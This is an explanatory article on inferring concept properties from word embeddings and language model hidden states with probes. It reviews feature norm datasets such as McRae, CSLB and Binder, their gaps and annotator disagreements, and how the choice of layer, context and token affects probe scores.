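# Inferring the properties of concepts from language model representations, and what the tests of it measure

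## What does it mean to infer a property from a representation?

Property inference is the task of predicting what is true of a thing from a list of numbers that a computer program has assigned to the word for it. The program is usually a language model, a neural network that learns to predict words from a large body of text. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It learns these numbers during training, and usually no single number stands for a property such as having wings or being sharp. Researchers want to know whether they can still infer from the vector for "owl" that an owl has wings, and from the vector for "knife" that a knife is dangerous. They check the answers against feature norms, which are datasets of the properties people list for things or the ratings people give them. The concept is what the word stands for, and a property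 is anything true of the concept, either outright ("has wings") or to a degree ("is bright"). Many papers call properties "features" or "attributes".

### How a word becomes a vector

The idea behind the task dates from the 1950s, when the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. This observation is now called the distributional hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Suppose a reader has never met the word, but sees that people sauté ongchoi with garlic, serve it over rice and eat its leaves with salty sauces. The reader has seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar sentences, and correctly guesses that ongchoi (water spinach) is a leafy green too. This is a simple case of property inference, because the reader now expects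 ongchoi to be green though no sentence gave its colour.

A computer can do something similar by counting. It goes through a large collection of text and tallies which words occur within a few places of each occurrence of "cherry". Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
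| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector, much shortened here. Words that people use in similar ways have their large numbers in the same columns, so their vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For counts, it ranges from 0, when the words share no neighbours, to 1, when their counts are in the same proportions across all columns. On these five columns, the cosine is 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital" but 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry", even though "pie" appears beside "cherry" seven times as often as beside "strawberry".

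A full count vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and nearly all of them are zero. According to *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024), it has become common to use a neural network to learn shorter vectors instead since the Word2vec program appeared in 2013. Word2vec adjusts each word's vector until it is good at predicting which words occur nearby. Two words with the same neighbours require the same predictions, so training makes their vectors more similar. Each word ends up with one fixed vector, called a word embedding, which is typically a few hundred numbers long.

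*Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) argues that if two words have many neighbours in common, people are saying similar things about both. This is a plausible reason to infer shared properties from shared contexts, but words can also share contexts because the things they stand for take part in the same events. "Coffee" and "cup" are closely associated, yet, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a drink and a manufactured container have practically no properties in common. Vectors learned from text can reflect both shared properties and this kind of association.

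*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model first cuts its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and looks up an embedding for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, each layer mixing in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The word "owl" therefore has a single word embedding, but a different hidden state for every layer and every sentence where it appears.

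### Working out "dog" from "cat" and "truck"

Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, explain the task with a toy example. The properties of two concepts, cat and truck, are already known. A cat, for instance, is a pet, has four legs and has claws. The dog has only a word vector and no list of properties. People use "dog" much more like "cat" than like "truck", so the dog should get mostly cat-like properties, such as being a pet, being an animal and having claws. Rosenfeld and Erk's list of inferred properties also includes "meows". Inference from similar use transfers false properties along with true ones, and with only two known concepts the procedure cannot tell them apart. With hundreds of known concepts, some of them furry pets that do not meow, a method has a chance to learn which differences between vectors matter for which property.

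Each concept has a vector *x* of *d* numbers and a list *y* of *m* property values, one for each property in the dataset. A value may be a yes or no, the number of people who listed the property, or an average rating. The task is to find a function from *x* to *y*. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses vectors of 768 numbers from BERT, an early and much-studied language model. It maps them to the 2,526 properties in a dataset of 541 concepts by the psychologist Ken McRae and coworkers.

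The researcher fits the function on some of the concepts, the training concepts, and scores it on others, the test concepts. Herasimchyk and colleagues divide the concepts into ten parts and use each part once as the test set, so each function is fitted on about 487 concepts and tested on about 54. Without this split the score would be meaningless, because a linear function with a free weight for each of 768 numbers can usually reproduce any pattern of answers over 487 concepts, even a random one.

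A test concept is absent only from the data used to fit the function. The language model's training text normally contains the word "dog" many times, and the model's vector for the word reflects those uses. The function has to link that vector to "has claws" using what it learned from other animals and objects.

### Probes

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks call such a function a probe. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of features defined independently of the system. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and counts the property as present if the sum is high enough. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) train a separate linear probe for every property, so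 "is dangerous" and "tastes good" each have their own set of weights.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes decoding probes, which predict properties from vectors, from encoding probes, which predict vectors from properties. Property inference nearly always uses decoding. A decoding probe can do very well on "has wings" even if wings account for a tiny part of the variation among the vectors, so its score doesn't measure how prominent the property is in the representation.

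The language model stays frozen while the probe learns its weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, separates training the language model from using it to produce the vectors on which the probe trains. If training the probe could also alter the language model, it would shift the vectors for "owl", "knife" and everything else until they gave the right answers about wings, and a good score would describe the altered model rather than the original.

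A probe that recovers a property from a vector may do much of the necessary computation itself. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the eye. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but no linear read-out can recover it, and the brain has to process the signals much further. A sufficiently powerful probe on the retina might name the object correctly, but it would be doing much of the visual system's computation. The main reason to prefer simple probes is that the less a probe can compute, the more of its success must come from the vector.

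### Predicted, encoded, used

Suppose a probe passes its test on "owl". Three claims are then in the air, and the literature often slides from one to the next:

- "Has wings" can be predicted from the vector for "owl".
- The vector for "owl" encodes "has wings".
- The language model uses "has wings" when it processes text about owls.

We can test whether a property is predictable from a representation by scoring a probe on held-out concepts. The result applies only to that probe, that dataset and that way of extracting the vectors.

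Saying that a vector encodes a property is a stronger claim than saying that the property can be predicted from it, because encoding requires information about the property to be in the vector. Suppose a vector recorded nothing about owls except that they are birds. A probe trained on robins and eagles would correctly predict that owls have wings, even though the vector contained nothing about wings as such. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, distinguish a property that is "computable from" a representation from one that is "encoded in" it. They still think probing can legitimately establish that information is present, provided that researchers use simple probes and compare the score with control runs. Herasimchyk and colleagues are more sceptical about property inference as people usually practise it, and hold that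 accurate prediction alone does not show that an embedding contains the knowledge. Much the same group, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, call the step from accurate prediction to that conclusion the "prediction-as-explanation assumption".

This dispute is partly about what "encode" means. In the loosest of the senses that Baker and colleagues collect, an internal state represents anything on which it statistically depends, so long as the dependence is not spurious. By that standard, even the bird-only vector arguably represents wings, along with feathers, beaks and egg-laying. Baker and colleagues see this as a limitation, because when several things occur together in the world, the loose sense cannot identify one of them as the content of the state. Concluding that a model has learned that owls have wings, and not only that they are birds, requires a stricter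 sense of "encode" and better evidence than a score. Barez and colleagues also warn against inferring from low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

A model uses the information about wings in a vector if that information makes a difference to its later computation, for example to whether it writes that an owl flew off. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the failure to show use as a general problem for probing, which relies on a correlation between activity and the world rather than on the activity's role in later computation. A hidden state may well contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The philosopher Harding therefore makes information and use separate criteria for representation, in a proposal that *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. Testing for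 use means changing the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes. The question hardly arises for a plain word embedding like Word2vec's, because there is no further computation unless somebody feeds the vector into another program.

### What people want from it

How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. One purpose is to extend psychological datasets, which are expensive to collect. The McRae norms, for example, took about 725 participants, with thirty for each concept. *Feature2Vec* (2019) proposes that a program predict properties for new words, people check the confident predictions, and the confirmed ones be added to the dataset for the next round. Prediction is enough for this purpose, because a correct guess saves labour however it was produced.

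Another reason to infer properties from representations is to find out how much a learner could pick up from text alone. People learn about owls and knives partly by seeing and handling things, and a text-only model has done neither. If its vectors distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones, the way people write must carry that information, whether or not the model uses it. But the researcher has to be confident that the probe has found danger and not some broader category such as weapons.

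Interpreting a model is the most demanding purpose of property inference. Rosenfeld and Erk suggest that property inference could translate hidden layers into terms people understand, to help explain why a model rejected a loan application. Such an explanation is correct only if the model used the properties it lists. Properties that can be read from the hidden layers but had no effect on the decision would mislead the applicant.

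Research has moved from comparing lists of properties to probing large models. In *Concepts and properties in word spaces*, Baroni and Lenci (2008) did not train a probe, but compared the types of property that people give for a set of nouns with the types among the words that two co-occurrence models ranked highest for the same nouns. In 2012, Johns and Jones predicted an unfamiliar word's properties by summing those of familiar words, weighted by how similarly people use the words. They meant this as a theory of human learning. Around 2015, several groups of computational linguists replaced the weighted sum with trained mappings, which Rosenfeld and Erk were the first to compare systematically. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) applied the task to vectors that depend on the sentence, and Oneata and colleagues compared word embeddings and language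 models with networks trained on images. Most recently, in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used the hidden states of large language models to place 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. The positions correlated highly with human ratings, and when the researchers moved a word along one scale, the model's ratings of it on related scales also changed.

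## What do the property datasets record, and what do they leave out?

Nearly every test of property inference takes its correct answers from one of a few datasets, most of which began with people listing the properties of concepts.

### From lists to numbers

The McRae norms are the most widely used property dataset. Students at three universities received forms with ten blank lines for each concept and wrote down its physical properties, its uses and other facts about it, according to *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024). McRae and coworkers then merged different wordings of the same property and split composite answers, so "has four wheels" also counted as "has wheels". They kept a property for a concept only if at least five of the thirty participants had produced it, as Devereux, Tyler and colleagues explain in *The Centre for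 Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (2013). Herasimchyk and colleagues count 7,259 concept-property pairs in the resulting dataset, with 6 to 26 properties per concept.

Rosenfeld and Erk give these values for "knife":

| Property | People who listed it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| a utensil | 19 |
| found in kitchens | 18 |
| used with forks | 16 |
| a cutlery | 15 |
| is dangerous | 14 |
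| a weapon | 11 |

A probe has to predict these numbers, which are sometimes converted to percentages. Any property missing from the entry, such as "has wheels", gets a value of 0. The numbers measure how readily a property comes to mind, which is only loosely related to how true it is. Sixteen of the thirty people did not mention that a knife is dangerous, though presumably few of them thought it was harmless.

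Devereux and colleagues made a second set of norms, known as CSLB after their research centre in Cambridge. They kept the McRae concepts that British people would know, which excluded chickadee and caribou, and added others. Their first release covers 638 concepts. Thirty people described each concept online, and each had to give at least five properties by choosing "is", "has", "does" or "made of" from a menu and completing the phrase. The published norms include every property that at least two people gave.

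The partly processed answers for "turtle" show how the cutoff affects which properties are kept. Twenty-three people wrote that a turtle has a shell and eighteen that it swims. Three mentioned a beak, which is enough for the CSLB cutoff but not for McRae's. One wrote that turtles are cold-blooded, which meets neither cutoff. Two people are counted as saying that a turtle has a head because they wrote that it has a *small* head and the software split their answer, as it did with "has four wheels".

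Devereux and colleagues compared the two sets on the 415 concepts that appear in both, using the same cutoff of five and leaving out categories such as "is a bird". The CSLB norms have about 14.4 properties per concept and the McRae norms 12.2. The number of properties a concept has in one set correlates at only 0.35 with its number in the other, so a long entry may partly reflect who happened to answer and how the researchers merged the answers. The similarities between concepts are more stable, since two concepts that share many properties in one set tend to share many in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

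Both of these collections contain only concrete things. Vinson and Vigliocco (2008), in *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, added events. Their 456 words include 169 nouns for objects, 71 nouns for events and 216 verbs, and twenty students described each word. They discarded properties that were rare across the whole dataset but set no minimum for a single word, so the entry for the verb "chirp" includes "wing", which only one student listed, along with "bird", which all twenty listed, and "noise", which seventeen listed. That left 1,029 properties in total and about 28 per word, which is twice the number per word in the McRae norms.

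The largest listed norms are in *English semantic feature production norms* (Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell, 2019). Buchanan and colleagues combined the McRae norms, those of Vinson and Vigliocco, and their own earlier collection with lists for 1,914 new words, which crowd workers wrote for five cents each. The total is 4,436 words, about 70% nouns and most of the rest adjectives and verbs. They reduced the answers to single root words, so "four legs" became "four" and "leg", and "leaving" and "left" both became "leave". This makes answers easy to match but loses some meaning, since "leg" could come from an animal that has legs or from a garment that covers them.

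Buchanan and colleagues also checked whether their participants had described the words or merely free-associated. They looked up each word-property pair in an older dataset for which people had named the first word that came to mind. That dataset contained 52% of the pairs in their own collection, compared with 24% of those in the McRae norms and 15% of those in Vinson and Vigliocco's. They attribute the difference to the adjectives and other parts of speech that only their collection covers. They also note that the associations were mostly weak, with about one person in nine naming the associated word. Still, a probe that does well on the Buchanan norms may owe more of its score to associations like "coffee" and "cup" than one that does well on McRae's.

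### Ratings and taxonomies

The Binder norms use ratings instead of lists. Participants rated about 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 dimensions of experience, such as taste and brightness, and each value is the average rating. Herasimchyk and colleagues drop three dimensions that do not apply to some of the words (adjectives have no rating for "caused", for example), which leaves 62 dimensions with a rating for every word. Every word therefore has a value for brightness, even if nobody would have thought to list brightness for it. But someone had to choose the dimensions in advance, and there is none for having wheels or laying eggs. The average also doesn't show whether raters agreed. A 3 may mean that everyone gave a middling rating, or that half the raters chose 0 and half chose 6.

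Rosenfeld and Erk built two further datasets from reference works. The General Inquirer is a dictionary that sorts the senses of words into categories of sentiment and social significance, such as "negative" or "political". Rosenfeld and Erk treat each category as a property, and a word's value for that property is the share of its senses that fall into the category. "Argue" has two senses in the dictionary, to quarrel and to present reasons, and only the first is negative, so its value for "negative" is 0.5. The resulting dataset has 8,488 words and 181 properties.

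Rosenfeld and Erk's other source is WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges word senses in a hierarchy of categories. A word's properties are all the categories above it, so "lime" has the property "fruit" even though more specific categories come in between. Each property's value is the share of the word's uses that belong under that category, counted in text with the senses marked. For "dance", the value is 0.79 for art and 0.16 for social gathering. The dataset has 4,161 words and 4,431 properties. Rosenfeld and Erk warn that the values in both datasets describe how often a word is used in a given sense, and should not be read as the importance of the property.

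A zero has a different meaning in almost every one of these datasets:

| Dataset | Concepts | A value of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 concrete nouns | fewer than 5 of 30 people listed the property |
| CSLB | 638 concrete concepts | fewer than 2 of 30 people listed it |
| Vinson and Vigliocco | 456 words for objects and events | none of 20 people listed it |
| Buchanan | 4,436 words of all kinds | too few people used the word, usually under 16% |
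| Binder | about 535 words | the raters saw no connection |
| General Inquirer | 8,488 words | no sense of the word is in the category |
| WordNet | 4,161 words | no marked use of the word is in the category |

### Missing because it is obvious

In the WordNet dataset, a 0 is close to a real "no", because anything that belongs under "bird" automatically belongs under "animal" too, though a rare sense may be absent from the annotated text. Norms built from listed properties don't fill in properties this way, so they can contain false negatives, which are true properties with a value of 0. Oneata and colleagues note that teeth are recorded for the tiger but not for the cat. Sommerauer (2020) reports in *Why is penguin more similar to polar bear than to sea gull?* that the CSLB norms record legs for several birds but not for the owl, the duck or the eagle. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen report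 in *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning* that 18 of the 36 concepts listed as birds in the same norms lack the property "is an animal".

These gaps come from the way people answer. Kremer and Baroni (2010) report in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian* that McRae and coworkers thought their own norms were biased towards properties that distinguish one concept from another. Participants may have thought they were supposed to list such properties, or these properties may simply stand out more. Vinson and Vigliocco explicitly told participants to list features that would "uniquely identify that word even among similar words". Someone following this instruction for "owl" would write that it hunts at night, but not that it has legs.

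McRae and coworkers saw the bias as a strength, because very general properties do little to help people identify objects or understand language. That view is reasonable in a study of how people recognise an owl, but the bias is a serious defect when testing whether a vector carries the information that owls have legs, because the datasets are most likely to omit a property where it is most obvious.

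False negatives distort both training and testing. The probe is trained on cats as examples of things without teeth, so it has to find some difference between cats and tigers that fits the labels. In testing, a probe that correctly predicts that owls have legs is marked wrong. More training data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the errors are not random. A probe could even improve its score by learning when people tend to mention legs instead of which animals have them.

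Some properties are missing because they are hard to put into words. Kremer and Baroni mention the position of a door handle and the particular way an animal moves. We recognise many animals by their movements, but nobody writes a movement down unless it has a name, as a frog's jump does. The answers may also describe a particular thing rather than the concept in general. Buchanan and colleagues cite the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's suggestion that people asked about dogs may think of one dog, perhaps their own, and describe that.

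The properties recorded also depend on who is asked. Kremer and Baroni collected lists for the same 50 concepts from German-speaking and Italian-speaking pupils at schools in the same city, Bolzano. At least ten pupils gave the same property for the same concept in 187 cases in German and 196 in Italian, and 117 of these cases were common to both. So nearly four in ten of these popular answers were given by fewer than ten pupils in the other language.

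### Properties with a single owner

The McRae norms cover 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, which make about 1.37 million possible pairs. Only 7,259 of these pairs, about 0.5%, have a value above 0. The Buchanan norms are even sparser. A program that answered "no" for every pair would be right more than 99% of the time on either dataset, so plain accuracy is a useless measure.

About 67% of the McRae properties belong to only one concept, so no method that learns each property from examples can predict them. If that concept is in the training set, no test concept has the property, and if it is in the test set, the probe has no example to learn from and the pair counts as a miss, however good the vectors are. The remaining third of the properties have fewer than seven concepts each on average, which is very few for learning a pattern over hundreds of numbers.

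Some of these properties belong to a single concept only because of which words were on the list. Devereux and colleagues note that the dandelion is the only flower in the McRae norms, so "is a flower" looks peculiar to dandelions. They added the buttercup, daisy, sunflower and pansy to the CSLB list, and tried to give every other concept at least one close relative. Different wordings of one property can also make it look like several rare ones. Careful merging reduces both effects, but many properties really are rare, and people trying to distinguish a concept from its neighbours will keep producing them.

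### Asking about one pair at a time

Researchers could fill in missing answers by asking people directly whether an owl has legs, instead of having them list what they know about owls. Covering every concept-property pair in the McRae norms would take 1.37 million questions, each answered by several people. Rosenfeld and Erk mention a small, complete dataset by the linguist Aurélie Herbelot, which has a value for every pairing of 72 animals with 54 properties, or 3,888 pairs in all. Larger projects have had to choose which pairs to ask about, or use language models for part of the work.

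Herbelot and Eva Maria Vecchi had three native speakers of English rate how general each property in the McRae norms is, choosing "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all" for each concept-property pair. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), which uses these ratings, gives the example that all guitars are musical instruments but only some are electric. The ratings separate how many guitars have a property from how many people think of it, which the McRae counts mix. But they cover only pairs that somebody had listed, so the fact that owls have legs is still missing.

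Other annotators have judged pairs that nobody listed. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) reports that 556 people judged about 10,000 pairs true or false. They were told to accept a property that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog, and to go by common consensus on subjective ones such as "cute".

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, wanted negative examples that people had checked. They started with the CSLB properties that at least twenty concepts have, and used logic or common sense to label more concepts. For example, a bird is an animal, and food almost certainly has no wheels. They checked the results by hand, but found these negatives too easy. If everything without wheels is a food, an animal or a plant, a probe can pass the test by recognising vehicles. They therefore looked for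 words whose vectors are close to those of "car", "sledge" and "ship", and asked crowd workers whether each of these things has wheels. Of the four possible answers, Sommerauer and Fokkens counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, and set the "possibly" cases aside.

With Vossen, they later designed a larger dataset on the same principle, for 22 properties that cut across the usual categories. For "fly", seagulls, aeroplanes and bees are positive examples, and penguins are a negative one that closely resembles some of the positives. They needed annotators because they found few negative examples in their first pass through existing norms, dictionaries and word vectors, as people rarely have a reason to record that something lacks a property. For "sweet", they found 28 words that probably have the property and one that probably does not, with another 145 undecided. For "round",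 they found 37 probable positives and two probable negatives.

### Is a leopard yellow?

People disagree when they answer direct questions about properties. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020) describe the annotation for the new dataset in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*. They turned each concept-property pair into up to ten statements, for example that the property is typical of the concept, that it is one of a few possibilities, that it is rare or that it is impossible. Ten crowd workers then agreed or disagreed with each statement.

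In an example from Sommerauer, all ten workers agreed that being sweet is typical of honey. For "made of wood" and "beam", however, five agreed that the property is typical and three that it is impossible, presumably because some were thinking of timber and others of light. Neither group is wrong, and a single word embedding can hardly fit both answers.

The three researchers, experts who had designed the task, also annotated 154 of the statements themselves. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It rose from 0.51 to 0.72 after they discussed their differences. Even after discussion, they could not agree on an answer for 23 statements. The rate of unresolved disagreement may well be lower for the whole dataset, because they had deliberately included statements on which the crowd was divided.

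Sommerauer and colleagues trace the disagreements to several causes. Whether a leopard is yellow depends on where a person draws the line between yellow and brown. A hot chutney may be spicy or fresh from the stove. A trumpeter may be a musician, who doesn't fly, or a bird, which does. People also differ on which things are similar to an arrow, and so on whether it flies in the same way as those things do. Because such differences are legitimate, the researchers checked whether workers contradicted themselves, for example by calling the same property both typical and impossible, rather than how often they agreed with others. When they used this test to select answers, the resulting labels matched the expert ones well, even though agreement across the crowd was low.

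Probes are usually scored as if a definite set of concepts had each property and all other concepts lacked it. This is nearly true for "has wheels", but for "is yellow" or "is dangerous" the set depends on who is asked and how. Fourteen of the McRae participants listed a knife as dangerous, while Sommerauer and Fokkens class kitchen knives as not dangerous in the title of their paper. The datasets also differ in how they treat variable properties. "Brown" for a dog is simply true under the instructions for the 786 concepts, would be "some" on Herbelot and Vecchi's scale, and would probably have been one of the "possibly" cases that Sommerauer and Fokkens left out. The same probe output for "dog" could therefore be right, partly right or untested, depending on the dataset.

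Leaving out the disputed pairs makes the test cleaner, but the score then applies only to properties and concepts with clear boundaries. Sommerauer prefers to keep the disagreement in the dataset as information about each pair. Researchers can then check whether a probe fails on honey, where everyone agrees, or only on cases like the beam and the leopard, where people disagree.

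## How is the vector for a concept taken from a language model?

The feature norms have one entry for "owl", but a language model has many hidden states for it. To predict the owl's properties, a researcher has to turn these into a single vector. That means choosing a layer or range of layers, giving the model either the bare word or sentences that contain it, and deciding what to do when the model splits the word into several tokens. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) compared many of these options for BERT, but researchers still do not agree on a method.

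Oneata and colleagues show how much the method of extracting a vector matters, because they published their failed attempts along with the one that worked. They predicted 278 properties from the McRae norms for 1,854 kinds of object, after the language model GPT-4o had judged every pair of object and property. Their main text-only model was Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters and 18 layers. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the concepts that have a property and raises few false alarms. They then subtracted the score expected from guessing based on how common the property is.

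| Input to Gemma | Tokens of the word | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word alone | mean | 0 | 18.8 |
| the word alone, after a space | mean | 0 | 32.8 |
| ten sentences | mean | 1 | 36.5 |
| ten sentences | mean | 18 (last) | 44.9 |
| ten sentences | last | 18 (last) | 48.8 |
| ten sentences | last | 9–18, averaged | 49.8 |

The same kind of probe scored 39.1 on GloVe, a set of ordinary word embeddings from 2014. Gemma's vectors appear to carry far less information about properties than GloVe's going by the top row, but considerably more going by the bottom row.

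### The input embedding

Layer 0 holds the token embeddings, before any processing. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so using layer 0 means treating the language model as a source of ordinary word embeddings. Herasimchyk and colleagues take their BERT vectors from this layer. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves it out, on the grounds that it tends to reflect the word's identity more than how context shapes its meaning.

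Words split into several tokens are a particular problem here. Gemma splits "aardvark" into "aard" and "vark", and at layer 0 neither token's vector contains any information from the other. Oneata and colleagues also found that Gemma's tokenizer treats a word differently when a space comes before it, as it would in a sentence. Adding the space raised the score by 14 points, presumably because the form with a space was far more common in Gemma's training data.

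### The word alone or in sentences

For the later layers, Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences about each concept, ran the sentences through Gemma and averaged the vectors for the concept's name. Their first run with sentences also took the vectors from layer 1 instead of layer 0, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sentences.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, varied the context separately from the layer. They tested ten models on 58 measures of words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is, and took the vectors in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word owl?" (with each word in turn), and as an average over 50 sentences from the web. Context made all 58 measures easier to predict, with a median gain of 0.112 in the share of variance explained, after subtracting the result for shuffled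 data. The 50 sentences did somewhat better than the question, but the question takes a fiftieth of the computation, and they consider it good enough for large studies.

Oneata and colleagues gained nothing from using 50 sentences instead of ten. A more serious concern is that the sentences may supply the properties being tested. If GPT-4o writes that the owl spread its wings, the vector for "owl" may pick up wings from that sentence, whatever the model had already learned about owls. To test this, the researchers asked for another 50 sentences per concept that avoided naming the concept's properties. The score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, which suggests that explicit mentions contribute little. Indirect hints are harder to remove, since a sentence about a nest in a tree also suggests wings.

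### One token or all of them

Gemma, Llama and the GPT models are decoders, so each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. When Gemma processes the "aard" in "aardvark", it has not yet reached "vark", and the word could still be "aardwolf". Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole name. Using it instead of the mean raised Gemma's score from 44.9 to 48.8.

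BERT and DeBERTa are encoders, in which every token's hidden state depends on the text on both sides, so the first piece of a word can reflect the rest of it. For DeBERTa, Oneata and colleagues averaged all the tokens. Other researchers use one rule for both encoders and decoders. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) always takes the last token, and Tikhomirova and Wulff always take the mean. The last token is a riskier choice for longer expressions. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which represents a whole description of a colour with one vector, reports that last-token vectors can be unstable in decoders and normally pools all the tokens.

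A decoder's vector for "owl" also leaves out everything that comes after the word in the sentence. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting a decoder use the words on both sides would improve its vectors. Probes were used to predict, from the vector of each word in a five-word sentence, whether the subject was animate. From the word before the subject, a probe on a small Llama model was right 55% of the time, close to chance, while one on BERT was right 94% of the time. Extra training that let Llama use both sides raised its accuracy to 98%. But its accuracy from the last word of the sentence fell from 94% to 77%. Further contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart, raised it to at least 96%.

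Reading in one direction was a small handicap for predicting properties of the word itself. When Feng and colleagues predicted how concrete people judge a word to be in a given sentence, plain Llama and BERT both reached correlations of about 0.8. Letting Llama use the words on both sides, without the contrastive training, lowered its correlation to 0.72. Researchers who want to infer a concept's properties therefore have little reason to modify a decoder first.

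### One layer or several

Many studies use the last layer by default, which would have worked poorly for DeBERTa. In tests by Oneata and colleagues, its last layer scored 31.4, while the average of layers 0 to 6 scored 45.5. Gemma's upper half scored 46.6 and its lower half 41.8, using the mean of the tokens. Averaging the upper layers gained only one point over Gemma's last layer alone, so averaging layers helped mostly where the last layer was poor.

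Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layer was never the best for any combination of model and measure. They attribute this to training, which shapes the final layers for predicting words and may make other information harder for a linear probe to reach. They also found that a word's frequency is easiest to read in early layers, and its pleasantness or concreteness in later ones.

Studies conflict on which layers to take the vector from. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study in which word meaning was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in the decoder Llama 2, and adds that later layers are usually more informative in encoders. Oneata and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma and DeBERTa. Representations also don't shift steadily from a word's form to its meaning as the layers get deeper. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality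 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe can easily identify the input token from the earliest layers, does worse in the middle, and partly recovers later before declining again near the end.

Trying several layers is therefore sensible, but it complicates comparisons between models. Oneata and colleagues searched for a good way to extract vectors from their language models but used only the last layer of the image models, which may have favoured the language models. Tikhomirova and Wulff estimate that the choice of context alone can matter as much as the choice of model.

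### What an average loses

Averaging a word's hidden states over many sentences merges its senses. The vector for "bat" mixes the animal with the sports equipment, in proportions that depend on the sentences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an earlier model called ELMo, one fixed vector per word accounted on average for less than 5% of the variance among the word's hidden states. Much of the remaining variance may be unrelated to the concept's properties, since fixed vectors made from these hidden states often did better than ordinary word embeddings on standard tests of word meaning.

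Some of the information lost by averaging concerns properties, because people's judgements of a concept's properties change with the sentence. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, point out that a knife suggests harm in "he cut himself with a knife" but not when somebody is chopping vegetables. They had 921 people rate 323 concept-property pairs from 0 to 6, using dimensions from the Binder norms. The average rating was 3.23 for words alone, 4.23 in sentences that a language model wrote to strengthen the property and 2.67 in sentences it wrote to weaken it. The shifts are probably smaller in ordinary text, which isn't written to produce them. Even so, a vector averaged over all kinds of sentences cannot reproduce them.

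### Training on averages, predicting single uses

In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk predicted the properties of a word as used in a particular sentence. The norms describe words rather than particular uses of them, so they provide no training data for single uses. For each word in the norms, Chronis et al. therefore averaged BERT's layer-8 vectors from up to 200 sentences, either all together or in five clusters of similar uses, and fitted a regression from these averages to the properties. The regression accepts any vector from the same layer, so it can be applied to a single use, such as "hose" in "I watered my flowers with the hose".

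This works only if the function also gives sensible answers for vectors that are not averages. Chronis and colleagues knew of no norms for words in context, so they first tested it indirectly, on texts in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of each word. For about a million pairs of uses of the same noun, they compared the similarity of the predicted properties with the closeness of the two senses in WordNet. With the best method for the McRae properties, the correlation was 0.41, the same as for the original BERT vectors, so the function had kept about as much information about senses as those vectors contained. The best correlation for the Binder dimensions was 0.30. Label propagation, which spreads properties from known words to nearby ones, does well on averaged vectors but tends to give every use of a word the same properties, and its correlations were close to zero for both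 McRae and Binder.

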